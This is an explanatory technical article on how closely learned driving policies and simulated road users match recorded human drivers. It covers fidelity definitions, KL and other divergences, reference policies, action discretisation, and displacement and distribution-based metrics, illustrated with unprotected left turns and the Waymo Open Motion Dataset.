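# Measuring how closely learned driving policies match recorded human drivers

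## What does it mean for a driving policy to be faithful to human drivers?

A driving policy is a rule that maps what a driver observes (the road, the signals, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles) to probabilities over the driver's next actions. In current research the rule is usually a trained neural network. Developers use these policies in automated cars and in simulators, where they control the simulated road users, called sim agents, that an automated car meets during testing. In both settings developers often judge a policy by its fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour matches that of human drivers in a dataset. Fidelity can refer to at least three different properties, and a policy can have one without the others.

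A driver making an unprotected left turn has no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic and must pick a gap in it. Ragland, Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic*, filmed such turns at five intersections in the San Francisco Bay Area. No driver took a gap shorter than three seconds or refused one longer than twelve. In between, drivers differed, accepting 15% of 4.1-second gaps, half of 6.0-second gaps and 85% of 8.6-second gaps.

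Now suppose a car's sensors recorded every road user's position ten times a second during one of these turns. This recording is called a log. A researcher can load its opening moments into a simulator and have a policy drive the turning car from there. Each simulated run is called a rollout. Because the policy outputs probabilities, the car may wait in one rollout and go in the next.

### Training and testing a policy

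Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, takes what the human driver saw at each moment as input and adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to what the driver then did.

Self-play needs no recorded driving. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, and copies of the policy being trained drive every vehicle in the scene. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward does not measure resemblance to human driving, so a policy could collect it by driving in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, as long as all its copies drove in a compatible way. *SPACeR* (2025), which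 also trains by self-play, likewise notes that such rewards encourage safety and efficiency but do not guarantee realism.

A driving policy can be tested in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the policy always sees recorded states, so if it creeps forward at second three, the next frame still shows the car where the human driver had it. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next, as they would on a road. A cloned policy that creeps forward slightly too early then faces a scene slightly unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to err again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such errors compound until the car is far from anything the human did. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that error on held-out recordings and performance in actual operation often diverge dramatically.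 A good open-loop result is therefore weak evidence about how a policy drives.

Log replay is a common compromise. The policy controls one vehicle in closed loop while all the others repeat their recorded movements and do not react. This fails predictably in the left turn. If the human driver waited and the policy goes, the oncoming car continues as though the intersection were empty. If the human went, the oncoming driver may have slowed to let the car through, and the replayed car will then slow down even when the policy waits.

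### Three meanings of fidelity

- *Repeating the recorded path.* The simulated car ends up where the recorded car was, at the same moments. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between the simulated position and the recorded one at the same moment.
- *Matching the distribution of human behaviour.* Over many rollouts and many scenes, the policy does each thing about as often as people do. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, adopt this meaning for their public benchmark of sim agents.
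- *Blending in.* Human drivers sharing the road with the policy can anticipate it and coordinate with it, much as they do with each other.

A policy that memorised the log of the left turn would score perfectly on the recorded path. But if the oncoming car were a little slower than it was in the log, the same policy would turn into it. The policy would also make the same choice every time, whereas choices vary across any population of drivers.

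A policy that matched the distribution would take six-second gaps about half the time. On any given log it might then be several metres from the recorded car because it waited where this driver went. The two meanings can therefore rank policies differently, as the 2023 entries to the benchmark show. Montali and colleagues report that the winning entry had the best realism score but strayed 3.9 metres on average from the recorded positions, while a lower-ranked entry strayed only 2.1 metres.

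Blending in requires less variety than matching the distribution of human driving. A car that took only gaps of nine seconds or more, and crossed them at an ordinary pace, would surprise nobody, but it would fail to match the distribution because its behaviour would be narrower than the human range. A car could also take the right proportion of gaps of each length while ignoring whether the oncoming driver is slowing to let it through. Its gap statistics would look human, but people would find it baffling to deal with.

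A policy trained by self-play without human data can be partly faithful to human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues found that such a policy's displacement error was 2.39 metres across the direction of travel and 13.33 metres along it. The policy mostly followed the human's route but drove it far too fast, finishing its episodes in 38 steps of 0.1 seconds each on average. A version that the team tied loosely to human data took 64 steps.

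Some work does not separate distribution matching from blending in. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* defines human-likeness as blending in, by which it means behaviour statistically consistent with that of human drivers. The essay openly assumes that such policies are more likely to work when they have to coordinate with people on real roads. This claim is plausible but empirical, and testing it properly requires human drivers who can respond to the policy. The usual substitute is log replay, in which the recorded drivers cannot react to what the policy does.

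The substitute makes results hard to interpret. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) scored a self-play policy from 0 to 100 on 1,000 interaction-heavy scenes, combining success at reaching the goal safely with comfort and lane-keeping. The policy scored 59.5 among traffic driven by self-play and 38.8 among replayed humans. They conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. But some of the drop probably comes from the replay itself. Two rule-based planners, which had no training partners to overfit to, lost 41% and 29% of their scores in the same switch, compared with 35% for the self-play policy. The contrast with a policy trained by imitation is more informative, because that policy's score rose from 33.3 to 37.7.

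### One history, one recorded future

All three meanings have the same difficulty. Given everything that has happened in a scene so far, *h*, human drivers as a population have some distribution over what comes next, *p*(future | *h*). The log contains only one draw from this distribution, and nobody can collect more because that exact *h*, with those cars at those positions and speeds, will never occur again.

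In the Bay Area figures, 85% of drivers accept a gap of 8.6 seconds. A policy that copies the population exactly goes 85% of the time at that gap, independently of what the recorded driver did, so it disagrees with the log with probability 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%. A policy that always goes disagrees only 15% of the time. Any score that counts agreement with the record therefore ranks the always-go policy higher, even though it is less human. Squared distance is a worse measure still, because at a gap of six seconds, the position that minimises expected squared error is the average of a car that has gone and a car that is still waiting. That position is somewhere in the oncoming lane, where no driver chose to stop.

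Montali and colleagues consider reconstructing the log a test of limited value because several actions are usually realistic at any moment. Dropping the comparison with logs altogether does not solve the problem. They point out that a policy can achieve a collision rate of zero by never moving, and that a car that never turns left does not drive like a human.

Pooling logs from similar scenes can show whether a policy goes as often as human drivers do. If a policy goes half the time at six-second gaps, no single log can show whether half is right, but a few hundred logs with gaps of about six seconds can. The pooled scenes must be alike in more than gap length, because drivers respond to other conditions too. At one San Francisco intersection, the gap had to reach 11.8 seconds before 85% of drivers would take it. *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data*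 (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) covers 60 junctions without signals in Washington state and North Carolina. It puts the critical gap for left turns, roughly the length at which drivers are as likely to go as to wait, at 6.2 seconds overall. Waiting more than nine seconds made drivers more willing to accept a given gap, and bad weather made them less willing.

A claim that a policy matches human behaviour always depends on a choice about which circumstances count as the same. In *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) put 17 people in a driving simulator and showed each of them the same four combinations of distance and arrival time, twenty times apiece. With arrival time held fixed, people turned in front of the oncoming car more often when it was 90 metres away than when it was 70 metres away, even though the farther car was moving faster (59 km/h against 46 km/h for an arrival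 time of 5.5 seconds). Pooling these turns by arrival time alone would average away a difference that the drivers acted on.

### Why fidelity is wanted

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* that road tests are slow, expensive and risky for bystanders, and that test tracks lack the unpredictability of real roads. Simulation avoids these problems only if the drivers in the test traffic react as people would. Montali and colleagues note that drivers replayed from logs look too aggressive because they hold their course whatever the automated car does. Hand-written rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car ahead, tend to make drivers too accommodating. In the left turn, a reckless policy would pass if oncoming traffic always yielded, and a sensible one would fail if it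 never did.

Useful test traffic has to include bad drivers too. Some designers also want to adjust how simulated drivers behave, for instance to make one car more aggressive on request. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey, warns that extreme settings can produce "sim-native" behaviour, which is consistent within the simulator but unlike any recorded human driving.

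A policy that will drive a real car also needs fidelity, because other people on the road rely on shared conventions about who yields, how closely to follow and how fast to take a turn. Test traffic should cover the whole range of human driving, including drivers who take a 4.1-second gap, but a deployed car has no obvious reason to drive like them.

### Many vehicles at once

When a policy controls every car in a scene instead of just one, each car's small departures from human behaviour change the situation the others must respond to. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) used highway data and found that policies trained to drive one car among replayed traffic became unreliable when they drove many, because one vehicle's small errors could destabilise its neighbours and eventually much of the scene. They gradually increased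 the number of controlled vehicles during training, up to 100, which made traffic steadier and reduced collisions.

The pattern persists in newer models. Cornelisse and colleagues tested SMART, a model trained by imitation on the full Waymo training set. It collided in 4.4% of cases when it drove one car among replayed humans and in 6.1% when it drove every car, even though replayed cars make no effort to avoid collisions. Their self-play policies showed the opposite pattern, so each kind of policy collided less often among the kind of drivers it had trained with. The self-play version without human data collided in 1.0% of cases among copies of itself and in 2.7% among replayed humans.

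Car-by-car fidelity also misses the statistical dependence between drivers' choices, which fidelity for a whole scene has to include. Suppose that at some gap length the turning driver goes half the time, and the oncoming driver slows in exactly those cases. A simulator could match how often the first goes and the second slows, but sample the two choices independently. Each driver would look human alone, but in a quarter of rollouts the turning car would go while the oncoming car held its speed, and in another quarter the oncoming car would slow for a car that stayed put.

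### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Most recent work takes its recordings of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), published by the American robotaxi company Waymo. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes 574 hours of recordings over 1,750 kilometres of road. Waymo lists the locations as San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. The dataset contains the position, size, heading and velocity of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, sampled ten times a second, along with a map and the state of the traffic signals.

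Waymo cut the recordings, 103,354 segments of twenty seconds, into nine-second scenes, each with one second of history and eight seconds of future. There are 486,995 scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing, and competitors can't see the futures of the test scenes. Because the scenes overlap, the training set totals about 1,230 hours, roughly three times the distinct footage behind it, and contains far fewer independent samples of human choice than scenes.

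Ettinger and colleagues selected the scenes in WOMD by searching a much larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, because cars in ordinary footage mostly go straight at a steady speed. The scenes are therefore not a random sample of driving, and a policy that matches them matches how people drive in busier situations. Software was also sometimes driving the recording car. According to Waymo's *Motion* specification, the data mix manual and autonomous driving without labeling which is which.

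Researchers also use the nuPlan, nuScenes, Argoverse, Lyft Level 5 and INTERACTION datasets, and the older NGSIM highway recordings. The recorded drivers in the 2018 experiments came from NGSIM.

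## How far are a policy's action choices from a human driver's?

The most direct way to compare a policy with human drivers is to compare their action probabilities in a single situation. Suppose a driver is approaching the left turn with an oncoming car in view. Human drivers brake with probability 0.70, coast with probability 0.25 and accelerate with probability 0.05. The policy's probabilities for the same actions are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The policy is clearly more cautious, but several measures can quantify the difference, and they penalise different mistakes.

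### Four measures on one example

Call the human probabilities *p* and the policy's probabilities *q*. Negative log-likelihood needs only one recorded action, *a*, and penalizes the policy by −ln *q*(*a*). The penalty is 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the recorded driver braked, 2.41 if the driver coasted and 4.61 if the driver accelerated. Over many drivers, the policy's average penalty is 0.906 nats. A policy with exactly the human probabilities would still average 0.746 nats, because drivers don't all choose the same action. This is the lowest possible average, and it equals the entropy of the human distribution.

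KL divergence is the part of the penalty above the floor. It averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, weighting each action by how often humans take it:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) ln[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)]

= 0.70 ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.09) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01)

= −0.1759 + 0.2554 + 0.0805 = 0.160 nats

Only one driver in twenty accelerates, yet that term alone is half the size of the total. Swapping the distributions makes the policy's own probabilities the weights, and the answer changes:

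KL(*q*‖*p*) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.70) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.25) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05)

= 0.2262 − 0.0919 − 0.0161 = 0.118 nats

Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint *m*, which here is 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*) = ½ (0.0285 + 0.0378) = 0.033 nats

It can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Total variation drops the logarithms and takes half the sum of the absolute differences:

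TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)| = ½ (0.20 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.20

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. Here that set is braking alone, which has probability 0.90 under one distribution and 0.70 under the other, so the distance is 0.20.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. *TMPO* (2026), which trains image generators, uses this bound to guarantee that no outcome loses more than that much probability. In the driving example, the bound is 0.28 and the true value is 0.20. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the policy's last 0.01 of probability is moved from accelerating to braking, the third term of KL(*p*‖*q*) becomes 0.05 ln(0.05/0),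 which is infinite, while the other measures barely change.

| Measure | Policy at 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | Policy at 0.91, 0.09, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL from human to policy, KL(*p*‖*q*) | 0.160 | infinite |
| KL from policy to human, KL(*q*‖*p*) | 0.118 | 0.147 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.21 |

KL(*p*‖*q*) penalizes a policy heavily for never doing something people sometimes do, but lightly for doing something people never do. At a six-second gap, about half of drivers go and half wait. A policy that goes 45% of the time, waits 45% of the time and otherwise stops in the oncoming lane, which no human does, would have a KL(*p*‖*q*) of only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. That is lower than the cautious policy's score. Its total variation, 0.10, is also lower, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.036, is about the same. The problem shows up only in KL(*q*‖*p*),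 which is infinite.

When a network's last layer is a softmax, a function that gives every action a nonzero probability, infinite values do not arise in practice, but very large ones do. Their size depends on exactly how small an action's probability is, and the network has had the fewest examples from which to learn these small probabilities.

### Which way round to take KL

Researchers who train a policy by self-play sometimes add a penalty for diverging from human driving, and they have to choose the order of the two distributions in the penalty. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) add the penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and call the result human-regularised PPO. They use KL(*p*‖*q*), replacing *p* with a reference policy, which is a model fitted to human data that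 stands in for human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues use the same order in their "spiced" self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) also uses it in NOMAD, a method for adapting a policy from one city to another. *SPACeR* uses KL(*q*‖*p*), which averages under the learned policy.

Machine learning papers usually call KL(*p*‖*q*) forward KL and KL(*q*‖*p*) reverse KL. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), forward KL is typically mode-covering and reverse KL is often mode-seeking when the model is not flexible enough to match *p*. A mode is a cluster of likely actions, such as going or waiting at a six-second gap. A mode-covering policy keeps some probability on both going and waiting, while a mode-seeking policy may concentrate on just one.

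The derivatives in that paper show why this happens. During training, forward KL adjusts each action's score in proportion to *q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*). If the policy in the example has almost stopped accelerating, the adjustment towards accelerating stays close to its maximum of 0.05. Under reverse KL, the adjustment includes *q*(*a*) as a factor. Once the probability of accelerating has fallen to 0.0001, the adjustment is only about 0.0006, some 80 times smaller, so the policy tends not to recover an action it has dropped.

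Wang and colleagues chose forward KL because it penalises a policy for dropping actions that the reference makes likely, while leaving it free to adapt where the new city requires it. Suppose the new city requires an action to which the old reference gives a probability of one in a million, with the rest on the old action. If the policy takes the new action 90% of the time and the old one 10%, forward KL is 2.3 nats and reverse KL is 12.1. But forward KL stays low only while the policy keeps giving the old action some probability, and at ten decisions a second, an action with a probability of 10% comes up about once a second.

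Experiments outside driving do not settle which order is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics and did better with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better. Its reference was a rough heuristic, and reverse KL forced the model to imitate the heuristic's flaws. The *SPACeR* team tried both orders for a baseline modelled on human-regularised PPO, reported the better result, and says its main conclusions did not change.

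Ease of computation matters less in driving than elsewhere when choosing between forward and reverse KL. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that estimating forward KL without bias requires samples from the reference, while reverse KL requires samples from the policy being trained. A driving policy usually chooses from a short list of actions, so both can be computed exactly by summing over the list.

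The choice between forward and reverse KL should therefore depend mainly on what the policy is for. Forward KL suits test traffic, which needs the whole range of human actions, because it penalises gaps in that range. Reverse KL suits a car that will carry passengers, because it penalises actions that other drivers have never seen.

| Work | KL averages under | Data behind the reference policy | Actions |
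|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | the reference | 30 minutes of WOMD | 651 pairs of acceleration and steering angle |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | the reference | 10 minutes to 30 hours of WOMD | forward, sideways and turning movement, binned separately |
| Wang and colleagues | the reference | 3,200 nuPlan scenes from another city | the same three movements, 256 bins each |
| *SPACeR* | the learned policy | the full WOMD training set | 200 short movement snippets |

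### The reference policy is a model too

With only one recorded action for each situation, researchers can compute negative log-likelihood but not KL divergence, which requires the human action distribution *p*. The lowest achievable negative log-likelihood is unknown, but it is the same for every policy and cancels when two scores are subtracted. Researchers can therefore use the scores to rank policies, but not to determine how far the best policy still is from human drivers. To get a KL divergence, they fit a reference policy to the logs and measure the distance to that, so the result includes the reference's errors.

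The errors can be large. Cornelisse and colleagues trained four references by behavioural cloning and tested them on unseen recordings. The average negative log-likelihood fell from 15.7 with 10 minutes of driving data to 5.3 with 30 minutes, 1.6 with three hours and 1.3 with 30 hours. Since the floor cancels when two references are compared, the 30-minute reference was about 4 nats further from the recorded drivers than the 30-hour one. By comparison, the whole divergence between human and policy in the braking example was 0.16.

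A reference can also be overconfident. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured the entropy of theirs at 0.10 nats on the recording cars in its training scenes and about 0.26 nats on vehicles or scenes outside its training data. A uniform distribution over all 651 actions would have an entropy of 6.48 nats. The low values may mean that human driving is that predictable from one tenth of a second to the next, or they may reflect memorisation. Each situation has only one recorded action, so a network can lower its training loss by memorising that action and giving it nearly all the probability.

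If the reference is overconfident, a policy that matches human drivers gets a worse score than one that copies the reference. Suppose drivers go half the time at some gap, but the reference, based on one driver who went, gives going a probability of 0.98. A policy that copies the reference scores zero on both forward and reverse KL, while a policy that goes half the time, as drivers do, scores 0.60 nats on forward KL and 1.27 on reverse KL. Reverse KL is higher because it divides by the reference's probabilities, and dividing by a very small probability gives a large ratio.

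*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolated the effect of an overconfident reference by holding its average action fixed and shrinking only the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, and the trained policy's performance collapsed or stalled. The *SPACeR* team saw a similar instability when running human-regularised PPO with that method's original actions, and had to set a minimum of 10⁻²⁰ for the reference's probabilities. An action at that minimum still adds 46 nats times the policy's probability of taking it. The problem did not appear with *SPACeR*'s own reference and movement snippets.

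Low divergence from a reference policy indicates good driving only if the reference itself drives well. The reference trained by Cornelisse and Vinitsky hit other vehicles in 12 to 14% of cases and left the road in 13 to 19% when it drove in closed loop, and a policy with zero divergence from it would do the same. In NOMAD's main experiment, the reference learned from drivers in Boston, who keep to the right, but the policy then had to drive in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The reference reached its goal 42% of the time when it drove in Singapore unchanged.

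It is also somewhat unclear whose driving the references represent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky, and later Cornelisse and colleagues, trained theirs only on the movements of the Waymo car that recorded each scene, because its position is the most accurate. Cornelisse and colleagues describe this as manual driving by an expert, but software sometimes drove that car, so the references may partly reflect how Waymo's software drives.

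### From recorded positions to actions

Logs do not record pedal and steering movements, so researchers have to infer the driver's actions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky worked out the acceleration and steering angle that would have produced each recorded movement using a bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. They then rounded these values to a grid of 21 accelerations and 31 steering angles.

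Replaying the inferred actions in the simulator tests how closely they reproduce the human driving. The recording car reached its goal in all 2,000 scenes when it was moved directly along its recorded positions. When it was driven by the inferred actions before rounding, it reached the goal in 85.7% of scenes and left the road in 5.1%. After rounding to the 651 actions, it reached the goal in 78.0%, left the road in 9.2% and collided in 3.3%. A finer grid of 31 by 101 removed most of the loss from rounding, but not the loss from the bicycle model. A policy that matched the inferred actions perfectly would therefore leave the road far more often than the human drivers did.

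Later work instead describes an action as a small displacement, meaning how far the car moves forward and sideways and how much it turns. Cornelisse and colleagues found that unrounded displacements reproduced the recorded path to within a millimetre on average, and displacements rounded to 512 bins per dimension to within about 10 centimetres. But when Wang and colleagues replayed human driving with rounded displacements, the rate of reaching the goal fell from 100% to 85% in Boston and 88% in Singapore. They warn that coarse bins make imitation worse, while very fine ones make it much harder for reinforcement learning to explore.

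The choice of bins also changes the divergence. If braking and coasting in the original example are merged into a single action, "not accelerating", the human probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05 and the policy's become 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL falls from 0.160 to 0.041 nats, even though the drivers and the policy are unchanged. Merging actions can only lower a divergence or leave it the same, so a KL value computed over 200 snippets is not comparable with one computed over 651 pairs. The number of bins can be unclear even within a single method. Different passages of the spiced self-play paper give it as 51, 127, 256 and 512.

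All four measures treat actions as unrelated labels. If a human always chooses one bin and a policy always chooses its neighbour, total variation is 1, its maximum, the same as if the policy had braked hard. Near misses are common with fine bins. The 30-minute reference in the spiced self-play work chose the exact recorded bin 36% of the time and a bin within five of it 87% of the time.

### When the reference sees more than the policy

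*SPACeR*'s reference receives the state and history of every road user in the scene. The policy receives only what is within 50 metres of its own car, with no history. The team compares this to a teacher with privileged information guiding a student.

Suppose that two oncoming cars are at the same distance and travelling at the same speed, but one has been slowing for the past second and the other has not. The reference goes in front of the slowing car with probability 0.9 and in front of the other with probability 0.1. The policy receives the same input in both situations, so it must use the same probabilities in both. If the situations are equally common, the policy matches the reference best by going with probability 0.5. Its average divergence from the reference is then 0.37 nats for forward KL and 0.51 nats for reverse KL, and more training cannot reduce either value.

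Zero divergence is therefore the wrong target for a policy with this limited view. Some of the measured divergence comes from what the policy cannot see and some from how it behaves, and the total does not show how much comes from each. Giving the reference the same limited view would remove the part caused by missing information, but it would make the reference a worse model of human drivers, who did see the other car slow down.

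### Logged states and visited states

An overall measure averages the divergences from many individual situations, so it depends on which situations are included. Behavioural cloning averages over logged states, the situations that human drivers got into. All four self-play methods average their penalty over visited states, the situations that the policy gets into as it drives.

A policy could behave exactly like a human except when the car is a metre off its line, where a human steers back with probability 0.99 and the policy does so with probability 0.10. The forward KL in that situation is 2.2 nats. People rarely drift that far. If such moments make up one in a thousand logged states, the average over the logs is 0.002 nats and the policy looks nearly perfect. In closed loop, the policy drifts off its line and stays there. If it spends a third of its time in that state, the average over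 the states it visits is 0.74 nats.

The reference policies also do better at matching human actions than at driving. The 30-hour reference policy of Cornelisse and colleagues came within five bins of the human action 95% of the time on held-out recordings. When it drove among replayed humans, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road only 67% of the time.

Averaging over the states the policy visits catches drift, but it relies on the reference's probabilities where they are least reliable. The reference's training data contains few examples of a car a metre off its line, so its probabilities there are largely guesswork. Cornelisse and Vinitsky, and later Cornelisse and colleagues, report that without a penalty, divergence from the reference keeps rising throughout training, even though the policy reaches its goals about as well as one trained with a penalty. Some of the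 rise must come from less human choices, but some may come from the policy entering situations where the reference no longer represents human driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also track the reference's entropy over the visited states, which helps to show where its predictions are uncertain, but in unfamiliar situations the reference can still assign high probability to actions a human wouldn't take.

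Different policies also visit different states, so their averages may describe different situations. If a policy stops and stays stopped, its average can come mostly from moments when the reference also predicts that a stationary car will stay stationary. Its divergence could then be low even though its behaviour over the whole scene is nothing like a human's.

The KL divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over states that humans reach for forward KL and over states that the policy reaches for reverse KL. *SPACeR* uses reverse KL on states the policy reaches, which matches the reverse case apart from the policy's limited view. The other three methods use forward KL on states the policy reaches, which does not give a divergence between trajectories in either order. Such a penalty may still train a good policy, but it is harder to interpret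 as a measure of how far the policy's driving is from human driving.

### Several vehicles

With more than one vehicle, a per-agent divergence compares each driver's choices separately, while a joint divergence compares the probabilities of combinations of choices. In the earlier example, the oncoming driver slows in exactly the half of cases where the turning driver goes. Human drivers therefore produce two combinations, each with probability 0.5, while a simulator that samples the two choices independently produces four, each with probability 0.25.

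Both per-agent divergences are zero, but the joint forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the joint total variation is 0.5. Joint reverse KL is infinite because two of the simulator's combinations never occur in the human traffic. In general, when the simulated drivers choose independently, the joint forward KL equals the sum of the per-agent forward KLs plus a term for how strongly the human drivers' choices depend on each other, which per-agent measures leave out.

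*SPACeR* computes its divergence separately for each agent, assuming that drivers choose independently within a step, given what everyone has done so far. This is mostly reasonable for steps of a fifth of a second, because people cannot react to each other that fast. Coordination then appears across steps, when one driver slows and another responds a moment later. If the assumption holds, a simulator whose agents all matched the human probabilities after every possible history would also get the joint behaviour right. However, the agents would need to see that history, and *SPACeR*'s policy does not. The assumption can also fail when drivers settle who goes first by flashing their headlights or waving, because the log records only the movements that follow.

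## How can simulated and recorded trajectories be compared?

Trajectories, meaning positions over time, are easier to get than action probabilities and a reference policy. Every simulator produces them, even one that runs on hand-written rules, and the logs already contain those of human drivers. Researchers can measure the distance between the simulated and recorded cars, or compare the distributions of features such as speed and following distance.

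### Displacement error

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between simulated positions *ŝ* and recorded positions *s* over *N* vehicles and *T* time steps:

ADE = (1/*NT*) Σ ‖*ŝ*(*i*, *t*) − *s*(*i*, *t*)‖

Final displacement error uses only the last time step. Researchers usually run several rollouts of each scene and report either the mean error or the error of the closest rollout, known as minADE.

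The mean punishes variety and the minimum rewards it. Take the left turn at a gap of 8.6 seconds, which 85% of drivers accept, and suppose that going and waiting put the car 20 metres apart on average over the rollout. With 16 rollouts per scene, three policies would get these expected errors:

| Policy | Goes | Mean error | Error of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | 100% | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
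| Matches human drivers | 85% | 5.1 m | 0.22 m |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 10.0 m | 0.0003 m |

The policy that always goes has the best mean error, and the coin-tosser has by far the best minimum error. The policy that drives like the population is not the best on either measure. It has a 7% chance of going in all 16 rollouts, and if the recorded driver waited, none of those rollouts is close to the recording. The coin-tosser's rollouts almost always include both going and waiting, even though it waits more than three times as often as people do.

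*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in real results. It ran 15 rollouts per scene with several models trained on logs from North American cities. One model, MTP, predicts each vehicle independently, while another, ESP, accounts for interactions. MTP's closest rollout was 1.47 metres from the log on average, compared with 1.56 for ESP. But MTP's mean error was 2.19 metres, compared with 1.60 for ESP, and 11.0% of its vehicles collided, compared with 4.1% of ESP's. At the final moment, however, MTP was closer on both the mean and the minimum. MTP's rollouts also differed far more from each other. Suo and colleagues report that spread as a measure of diversity, and warn that a model can score well on it by producing varied but unrealistic traffic.

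The minimum also depends on the number of rollouts, since adding one can lower it but never raise it. Taking the minimum over whole scenes is stricter than taking it for each car separately, because a single rollout has to match every car. Suppose five cars each face a choice between two options, and the policy matches each car's recorded choice half the time, independently. The chance that at least one of 16 rollouts matches all five cars is 40%. If each car may instead use its own best rollout, the chance that all five find a match is over 99.9%. Suo and colleagues take the minimum over whole scenes.

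Cornelisse and Vinitsky use a goal-conditioned version of ADE, in which the policy receives the recorded car's final position as its destination. This removes most of the uncertainty about the route, so the error mainly reflects how the car gets there. But the destination can also reveal what the recorded driver decided. If the driver was still waiting when the log ended, the destination is the stop line, and the policy no longer has to decide whether to take the gap. Goal-conditioned errors are therefore not comparable with those of a model that isn't given the destination.

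Displacement error combines timing errors and route errors. A car that follows the recorded route exactly, but one second late at 15 metres per second, has the same 15-metre error as a car that is 15 metres off to the side and has probably left the road. Splitting the error into parts along and across the recorded car's heading helps to distinguish these cases. Cornelisse and colleagues used this split to see that their self-play policy took the human's route too fast.

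Splitting the error into parts along and across the heading works less well in bends. Suppose the recorded car is six metres past a right-angled corner, while the simulated car is on the same route but six metres short of the corner. The error is six metres along the heading and six metres across it, although the cars differ only in timing.

### Distances between feature distributions

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced *BITS*, a traffic simulation method from Nvidia. They report displacement error only for reference, because it heavily penalises reasonable alternatives such as turning left where the recorded driver went straight. They prefer to compare distributions of driving features. A researcher computes a feature at every time step, sorts the values into a histogram, and measures how far the simulated histogram is from the recorded one. Common features are speed, acceleration,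 distance to the nearest vehicle, and time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction.

Several distances are available:

- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* works on histogram bins just as it does on actions. Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Symphony*, used it on path curvature. At each place where a lane branches, they recorded the average curvature of the branch that the vehicle took, then compared the simulated and recorded histograms over 201 bins. The result shows whether simulated traffic turns left, turns right and goes straight in the right proportions.
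- *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the probabilities, (1/√2) √Σ(√*p* − √*q*)², and runs from 0 to 1. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) used it on speeds and on the distances between vehicles.
- The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions. It needs no bins.
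- *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Xu and colleagues used a normalised version on histograms of speed and of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel *k*, a function that gives two values a high similarity when they are close. It compares similarity within each dataset with similarity between them: MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*), with *x* and *x*′ drawn from the recorded data and *y* and *y*′ from the simulated data.

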